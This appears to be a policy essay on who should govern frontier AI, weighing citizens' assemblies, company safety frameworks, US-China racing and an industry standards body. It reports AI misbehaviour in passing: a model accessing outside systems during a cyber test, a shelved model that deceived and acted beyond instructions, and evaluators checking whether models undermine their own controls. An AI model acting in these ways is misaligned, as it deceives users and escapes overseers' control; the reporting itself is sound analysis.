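In Ireland, the political steps after the citizens' deliberation took longer than the deliberation itself. The country's assembly spent five weekends on abortion, and the 13 months after its vote went on a parliamentary committee, drafting and a referendum campaign. An earlier Irish convention, in which ordinary citizens sat alongside politicians, dealt with same-sex marriage in one weekend in April 2013, and the referendum came 25 months later. Elected politicians can take just as long without an assembly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, which is 11 doublings at today's rate. The objection that assemblies are too slow therefore applies to most legislation too, and accepting it would mean leaving AI to the companies or to a president, whose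 supporters count speed among his advantages.

METR's doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put growth over eighteen months between 23-fold and 47-fold, so even the slower growth would hardly help the assembly. The doubling time may also shorten as AI does more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of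 the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, capabilities would double five times during a nine-month assembly.

However, a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as capable or as dangerous. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. AI is also improving less evenly than a single time horizon suggests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

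### Which answers would go out of date

A longer time horizon matters to an assembly only if it changes the answer to the question the assembly was asked. Suppose Congress had convened one in March 2025, when the best models could do tasks of about an hour, and asked it whether AI could break into a hospital's computers unaided and how much risk of such an attack a company may impose on patients. By late 2026 the answer about AI's abilities would have been badly out of date. The answer about acceptable risk would probably still have been good, since patients' lives matter just as much when models are more capable. But people's values can also change. Someone who has seen AI find a treatment for her own illness may accept more risk, so the assembly's judgement about risk would also need review every year or two.

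Using AI's speed as a reason to keep the public out of decisions about that speed is also somewhat circular. The pace results from choices, and an assembly would have more time if companies slowed down. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests deliberation may be a way "to slow things down just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and safe. This is a fair reply to people who treat the pace as fixed. But somebody would need the authority to hold the companies back while the public deliberates, and people who fear losing the lead to China will oppose granting that authority.

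### Deciding in advance

The most promising way around the problem is for the public to settle principles and trigger points early and for officials to apply them. Britain manages inflation in roughly this way. The government sets a target, and a committee at the Bank of England meets eight times a year to choose the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends a similar division of labour for AI. An assembly would say how much risk is acceptable and help set the limits of emergency action. Officials would diagnose and respond to incidents, and an assembly would later judge whether the officials had acted legitimately.

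How long the rules last depends on how the assembly words them. A rule that applied once AI could do a month of full-time work would take effect within ten months of November 2026, just after a nine-month assembly had finished writing it. The exact date would also be uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or more than four months of progress.

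A rule about harm would stay relevant longer than one about capability. An assembly could decide, for example, that no company may release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people. Somebody has to estimate that chance, though, and an official who is keen on the release will be tempted to estimate low. A later review might expose her, but people may already have died by then.

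An assembly cannot write a trigger for a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can decide what should happen when experts are unsure. It could require a company to wait whenever independent evaluators can't tell whether a model is below the limit. That rule would cover unforeseen dangers too, and it would give companies a reason to make their models easier to evaluate.

### Keeping a panel ready

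Organisers spend months recruiting and briefing an assembly before it can decide anything. A standing panel would already be recruited and briefed, so it could meet within days to consider a release. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people from across the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose among constitutions for AI models, some of which would come from the companies, but would not write their own. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months, has set topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019.

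Panel members would keep up with AI better than newcomers would, but their briefing would need constant updating because AI's time horizons would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year term. Lobbyists would also have two years to get to know them. The council's training materials would come from the government and industry experts it is supposed to check, so critics of the industry should contribute too. Shorter, overlapping terms would help limit lobbyists' influence but would require more briefing.

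### Deliberating in a day

Taiwan went from inviting the public to deliberate to passing a law in about four months, or slightly more than one doubling time. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about scam advertisements on social media, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. Organisers selected about 450 of those who volunteered to match the population. The participants met online for a day in small groups and backed measures such as making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. Parliament passed a law against fraud in July.

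The case was easy in some respects. Almost everyone opposes scams, the ministry wanted to legislate, and the minister, Audrey Tang, has championed public deliberation for years. A decision to delay an AI model that may cure diseases would divide people more, and a richer industry would lobby against it. A single day also gives participants little time to discover that their briefing left something out.

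A well-run deliberation can change the minds of a sample of 450 people in a day, but the millions who were not in the room will have heard none of the arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on random selection and deliberation rather than enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Ireland's long referendum campaign gave people outside the deliberation time to consider the arguments, so some of its 18 months were useful.

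### Getting help from AI

If AI speeds up research, it might speed up deliberation too. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study in *Science* of a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the statement with the best combined ranking. Members criticise it, the system revises it, and the members vote. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

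That is a modest advantage over a human mediator, but software can serve thousands of groups at once. The system did not check facts or keep people on topic, and members saw each other's views only through its drafts. So it could do some of an assembly's drafting, but it could not replace the cross-examination of experts.

Public bodies have since started using related tools. California first used its Engaged California platform to ask residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land (Weinberg 2026, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*). California is now using the platform to ask about AI's effects on work (Gardels, *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*).

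Weinberg is wary of using these tools mainly to save time. Putting 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours might produce a tidy report, he says, but it would skip the careful review that helps people understand each other. Summaries also tend to obscure disagreements and leave out unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 people mention a danger to one neighbourhood, it may appear in the summary only as "community impact".

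AI can cut the weeks that organisers spend sorting comments, but it doesn't make people think faster. A participant still needs several hours to take in an unfamiliar subject and longer to change her mind about it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Some decisions are too urgent for any of these methods. The times below are rough guesses.

| Decision | Time available | What the public could do |
|---|---|---|
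| Shut down a swarm of agents that has escaped | Minutes to hours | Set limits on emergency powers beforehand |
| Suspend a model after users find a way round its safeguards | Days | Set the grounds beforehand and review the decision |
| Release a finished model | Weeks | Decide, through a standing panel |
| Fix the highest acceptable risk of a catastrophe | Months | Decide, through an assembly |
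| Share the gains from AI | Years | Decide, through an assembly followed by a vote |

Secrecy, as well as speed, is an obstacle in the first two rows. Investigators of a cyberattack may have to keep details from a panel because those details could help the next attacker. The same would apply to military decisions and to live negotiations with another government, in which a president can't consult a hundred citizens between offers. But few decisions about AI's pace and direction are like this. If a company has spent months training a model, giving a panel a few more weeks to consider its release would add some delay, though much less than holding a nine-month assembly for every model.

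### Landemore's plans for a global assembly

Landemore has adapted her proposals to the shortage of time. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) proposed that the United Nations commission a global assembly to draw up a universal bill of rights for AI, with local assemblies to work out specific policies. One precedent was a pilot climate assembly in 2021, in which 100 people from around the world deliberated online for about 11 weeks. Early in 2024, Landemore endorsed plans for a permanent global assembly, which its supporters hoped to launch at a UN summit that September.

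By August 2026 she thought there might be no time to begin with such an assembly. Her essay that month responds to the economists' "We Must Act Now" statement. She agrees with all of it but objects that it calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentions society only as a beneficiary. The signatories were writing about economic policy and did not oppose consulting anyone. Her complaint about the omission is still reasonable, because they wanted to steer AI in a direction that benefits society but did not propose asking society which direction that is.

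Landemore suggests three tiers that run at different speeds. AI chatbots would first ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, producing a draft within months. People would then deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, to correct the draft. Citizens' assemblies in every country would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could approve, amend or replace the result. If time ran out, the world would at least have the draft. As evidence that the first tier is feasible, she cites Anthropic, which in 2025 had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week.

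This design suits an uncertain deadline because each tier is useful even if the next never happens. The quickest tier is also the least trustworthy, since it depends on companies with a stake in the answer and reaches only people who use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China, so a consultation through American chatbots would miss most of a country with a sixth of the world's people. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. American women had to wait until 1920, more than 130 years after the Constitution, so the comparison offers little reassurance to people left out of a hasty draft.

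In September she and Tang changed the topic from AI's direction to its pace. The companies were to run the August consultation, but neither companies nor national governments would run the September assembly, because its new job was to be a witness that all the rivals could trust.

### Whether waiting hands the lead to China

An assembly can meet while companies carry on training as usual, in which case the United States loses nothing by deliberating. It could lose its lead if it stopped training in the meantime. If the United States led China by six months and stopped all frontier training for nine, while China carried on at its old speed, China would end up three months ahead, with a time horizon almost 80% longer. If training continues, the danger is that the public might decide to slow down. That is an objection to a slowdown whoever orders it, and it applies equally to the one Amodei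 wants.

Trump takes the objection seriously. The day after Amodei's essay, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei also wants to keep the lead. He called for cooperating with China on pacing while continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it.

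Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Both rejected a slowdown on terms that would keep China behind, but neither objected to safety or to slowing down as such, and Guo said that all parties should work together. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

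Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But neither government has agreed to limit the pace of its AI development.

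### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the two countries. The companies and US officials use the larger race as their main argument against binding regulation. Landemore and Tang argue that ending it would remove the excuse for the domestic race. They consider both races stag hunts, in which everyone would prefer to cooperate but fears being the only one who does.

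In a made-up example, each country gets a payoff of 4 if both pace themselves. A country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a country that paces itself while the other races gets 0.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is better only if *p* is above 75%. Two governments that both prefer a slowdown could easily end up racing because each is only 60% sure that the other will pace.

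Verification can raise *p* by giving each side evidence that the other is keeping its word. It can also reduce the harm from betrayal, because a country that catches a cheat quickly can start racing again before it falls far behind. If this raised the payoff of pacing alone from 0 to 2, the expected payoff of pacing would be 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the required trust would fall from 75% to 50%. Quick detection matters because, at this doubling time, a rival that cheats for a month extends its time horizon by about 21%, while one that cheats for nine months increases it nearly sixfold.

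Suppose that racing against a rival who paces is worth 5, because the winner gets a lasting military and economic lead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Each country does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will pace, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness alone doesn't solve it, because a country that learns its rival has slowed down also learns that it can win by racing.

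A penalty could solve it. If other countries imposed a penalty of 2 on any country that raced while its rival paced, the 5 would become a 3 and the game would be a stag hunt again. Repetition might also help. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but if its rival then races forever, it loses 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. Rivals often keep agreements this way without a world government, but it fails if a country can win permanently in one round, and recursive self-improvement might produce a lead of that kind.

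Which game fits depends mainly on how dangerous the players think it is to race alone. If a safe victory is worth 5 and a catastrophe is worth 0, a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected value of racing alone to 4, the same as pacing together. A government that expects a higher risk is in a stag hunt, and one that expects a lower risk is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the government values a catastrophe at −15, because losing a race is much better than dying, the threshold falls to 5%. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that humanity is destroyed would then put him in a stag hunt. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests he is in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side sees a prisoner's dilemma, both will still race, because the other side has no reason to trust it.

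China's complaint also suggests that the two countries may not value a joint slowdown equally. If China had to slow down while chip restrictions kept it in second place, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to race, for a payoff of 3, even with perfect verification. Landemore and Tang are probably right that fear drives some of the race, but wrong to treat assurance as the whole solution. The United States would also have to offer China something, perhaps more chips in return for inspections, and both countries would need to expect a penalty for cheating.

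### A witness both sides would trust

Landemore and Tang argue that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can do some of the verification but can't reassure a rival government, because the companies choose the evaluators and set the thresholds they apply. A global citizens' assembly would not answer to any company, and its members would be hard to bribe in advance because nobody would know who they were until a lottery selected them.

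Ordinary people could not tell by themselves whether a data centre was secretly training a stronger model. They would need inspectors, so the assembly would choose the limits and vouch for the inspectors' independence. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems likely to accept the assembly's word at present. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would include about 17 people from China and four from the United States. The US government would suspect that the Chinese members could not speak freely, and the Chinese government might worry that American chatbots and briefing materials were influencing everyone else.

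Rivals have checked each other's compliance with a treaty without neutral inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. Each side trusted its own inspectors' reports. Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic would be harder to accept, because model weights are much easier to steal than a missile. A neutral body might be more acceptable for that reason, but its staff would have access to the same secrets, and either government might try to recruit them.

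A global assembly seems better suited to deciding where the limits should be. The two governments could agree on inspections without one, but they would have little right to decide how much risk the other four-fifths of humanity should face. An assembly could start on that question while the governments negotiate, and 11 weeks of online deliberation would take less time than one doubling.

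## Decisions led by the companies

Until a public body takes over these decisions, the companies that build frontier AI will make most of them, and some people prefer this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", according to Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*. He said in 2023 that nobody in government could get the rules right but that the industry roughly could. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for themselves, and in 2026 both had to decide what to do when caution would lose them business.

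### From testing to release

OpenAI's main safety framework is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The version of April 2025 has six steps:

1. Employees test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could speed up AI research itself.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make known routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
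3. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too.
4. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, accepts or rejects it.
6. A committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

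The third step requires the most judgement. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and two succeed. That failure rate is low, but criminals who made a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times. The framework has no numerical threshold for whether this is good enough, so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide, and its members work for the company that wants to release the model.

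Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has similar steps, and the chief executive shares the final decision with an officer responsible for the policy. California and the European Union now have laws that require some of this. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore keeps its own definition alongside the legal one and can change its own at any time.

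OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), which describes the rewrite, also reports that OpenAI tightened its test environments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). A procedure built mainly around release could do little about this incident, because the model was still in testing when it accessed those systems.

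### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, and AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal testing. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI cancelled the release because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. For example, an accountant who asked such a model to find an error in a spreadsheet might discover that it had also emailed her client and then denied it.

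Neither fault matches a threshold in the 2025 framework, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, so OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than the thresholds required. This supports leaving room for judgement, since a company that only followed the thresholds might have released the model. But an outsider who relied on them could not have predicted the decision, or objected if OpenAI had released the model.

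The decision also had a commercial cost. Basu reported that OpenAI was then trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors, and that Altman had delayed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Still, OpenAI had a strong interest in avoiding another scandal two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned. The case is good evidence that a company will give up some weeks of sales when many people are watching, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a year of sales.

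### The pause Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained the change by saying that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

In their place, Anthropic listed the precautions it would take whatever its rivals did and, separately, those it thought the whole industry should take. It also promised regular public reports on risk. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment would not apply if Anthropic were behind, and the company itself would judge whether the risk was significant.

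Kaplan's reasoning is respectable, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company. In November 2026 the company disclosed in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Because the old commitment was gone, meeting the threshold did not oblige it to stop training.

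OpenAI held back a model that it could probably have released under its published thresholds. Anthropic removed a written rule that might have required it to stop. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but each company was free to decide otherwise.

### Who can overrule management

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of Anthropic's directors, has used its power to appoint them. In May 2025, for example, it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. There is no public sign that it has ever removed a director or stopped a model. The February change was a fair test of its influence, because Anthropic's board was supposed to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees either agreed to drop the commitment or failed to keep it in place.

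The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. On paper, this gives the foundation more power over individual models than Anthropic's trust has. However, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling their own decisions. Jain's public explanation of the Astra decision came from management, and the foundation does not appear to have forced it.

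The nonprofit overruled management once, on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal right to remove him but could not keep the company together without him. A regulator would be harder to defeat this way, because it would also oversee any rival the employees joined.

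### The argument for company control

The best case for leaving decisions to the developers has four premises:

1. Developers learn what their systems can do before anyone else.
2. They can act on it within days.
3. They lose customers and lawsuits if their models cause harm.
4. They can correct a bad rule quickly, while a law might fix an early mistake in place.
5. Therefore developers should set their own pace, safety limits and release rules.

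Premise 1 is true, and the Astra case is an example. But the people who know about a danger may not be the people who decide. The day after OpenAI confirmed it had shelved Astra, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Companies may also describe what they know too favourably. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Knowing first helps the public only if someone with that knowledge can make the company act or warn people outside it.

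Premise 2 is also true and is the strongest part of the case, since few public bodies could have stopped Astra as fast. But companies can drop precautions as quickly as they adopt them, and competition gives them reasons to. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk would not rise much. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

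Whether premise 3 holds depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion and bring users another $3 billion in benefits, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, which exceeds the $8 billion in benefits, so the release would be bad for society. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. For a company of that size, the expected loss is at most $1.3 billion, so the release would still be very profitable. If the accident would instead do $100 billion in damage, with a 10% chance of happening, the company could pay for all of it and would have good reason to wait.

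History gives Premise 4 some support. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, Congress assumed that people who left email on a server for more than 180 days had abandoned it, and let investigators read it without a warrant. The rule is still in the statute, although a 2010 court ruling made it hard to use. A law on AI safety written in 2023 would probably look just as dated by now. But Congress can let an agency update the details, or give a law an expiry date. Companies that are free to remove bad rules can also remove good ones, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause after less than two and a half years.

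Together, the premises make a good case for letting developers run the first tests and act first in an emergency, but they don't show that developers should make the final decisions. Company control also isn't what Dahl called delegation, because the public never gave the companies this power. Amodei answered "No one. Honestly, no one" when a television interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman.

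### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have tried to answer some of these objections by giving outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. It promised in *An update on independent evaluators* not to veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

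OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working on an agreed set of questions (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI shelved Astra on the basis of tests like these, so Transluce will be checking the kind of evidence that the next such decision will depend on.

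Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the pilot falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious limit, because an employee with a warning might well not want her employer involved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run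 it, but that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes earlier principles in which the company asked for time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it, but much less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, who would be safer if they knew.

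Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is probably the most useful term in any of the agreements. METR, for example, was able to tell readers how heavily Anthropic had redacted its evidence on AI-accelerated research.

The evaluators can only advise, so their findings matter if they embarrass a company or give a regulator something to act on, and the United States has no AI regulator. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

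### A self-regulator with nobody above it

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department now does.

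The Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who fund it. Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in April, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took up the idea in July. Both wanted the federal government to supervise it. The administration considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Fortune (2026) describes as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without a supervisor.

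The difference matters because FINRA's powers come from the law and the SEC. The Cato Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, calls the SEC the "public backstop" of the system.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Must firms join? | Yes, nearly all brokers who deal with the public | No |
| Who reviews the rules? | The SEC, which can reject or change them | No public agency |
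| What can it do to a firm that breaks them? | Fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | The companies have not set this out |
| Who hears appeals? | The SEC, then the federal courts | No public body |

A developer that left the Authority could carry on as before, whereas a broker whom FINRA expels can no longer sell shares to the public. Meta, one of the largest developers, may never join, since its head, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the Authority is unlikely to get a similar overseer while Congress is deadlocked and the administration resists slowing AI down.

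Public supervision would also give the companies protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has let brokers and stock exchanges make agreements that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, because the SEC supervises those agreements. Without a supervisor, an Authority could probably publish a testing guide with little legal risk, but telling its members to train more slowly would be much riskier. It would therefore be least able to help with the pace of AI, which the companies say they most need to coordinate.

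Supervision doesn't guarantee that wrongdoing is caught, either. Bernard Madoff ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history from a firm overseen by both FINRA and the SEC, and neither caught him before he confessed to his sons in 2008. But the SEC could change its methods afterwards, and Congress could question its officials in public. If the Authority missed a similar fraud, only the companies that pay for it could insist on reform.

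### What the companies say about their right to decide

In its published principles, OpenAI supports making key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leaving them to AI labs alone. Its practical plans rely less on the public. In a later statement of policy plans, OpenAI promises to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support" and to press for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

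On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) picks out two of the document's principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets compared with people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. He considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

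That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve is still a limit. But the two principles leave open who would set it and who would judge the safeguards. If OpenAI did both, the principles would amount to a larger version of its existing framework. Downes notes that the measure OpenAI refers to is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives each correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better one might score 5. Perplexity scores would help outsiders follow how fast models are improving, and Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of its perplexity data an excellent sign. But nobody can tell from a perplexity score whether a model is safe. Somebody would still have to decide which score is too low for the safeguards available, which is again a judgement about acceptable risk.

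### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, around the time Anthropic went public, a group of prominent people attacked its reputation for caution in a public statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The signatories say Anthropic has used safety branding to court investors, "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy nonprofit that organised the statement, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

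The first charge is largely accurate by Anthropic's own account. The company warns about this danger and has reported that its models increasingly help build their successors. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February decision and its executives defended it in the press. The charge about lobbying refers partly to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and later agreed to revise.

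*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the signatories, who agree on little else. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the world to stop building superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, helped found a movement that wants to build it faster. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have their own business interests in the industry. The statement is therefore good evidence that people with very different aims distrust Anthropic's claim to special authority, but it doesn't help show who should have that authority instead.

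Anthropic's usual defence, which predates the statement, is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. This could be right, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can say the same. OpenAI's founders made a similar case against Google in 2015, and several of Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to develop AI more safely. Even if each founder sincerely believed the argument, it has probably sped up the race, because founders have used it to justify starting at least two new competitors.

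### A citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas would give outsiders a share of the power inside a company. OpenAI's founders saw a conflict between profit and the interests of humanity, so they put a nonprofit board in charge and gave it a duty to put humanity first. Landemore and Tasioulas propose that a global citizens' assembly replace or join the board's appointed members, as Landemore explains in the article for Democracy Without Borders. Such an assembly could do more than give advice, unlike the public forums that companies have sponsored.

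Replacing the board entirely with an assembly seems a poor idea, because a board approves budgets, hires the chief executive and responds to lawsuits, and a hundred people who meet a few times a year could not do this well. Adding an assembly with one or two defined powers is more promising. For example, the foundation's safety committee, which can already halt a release, could keep examining the evidence and advise the assembly on how dangerous a model is. Any model that reached the Critical threshold would then need approval from the assembly, where ordinary people would decide whether the danger was acceptable.

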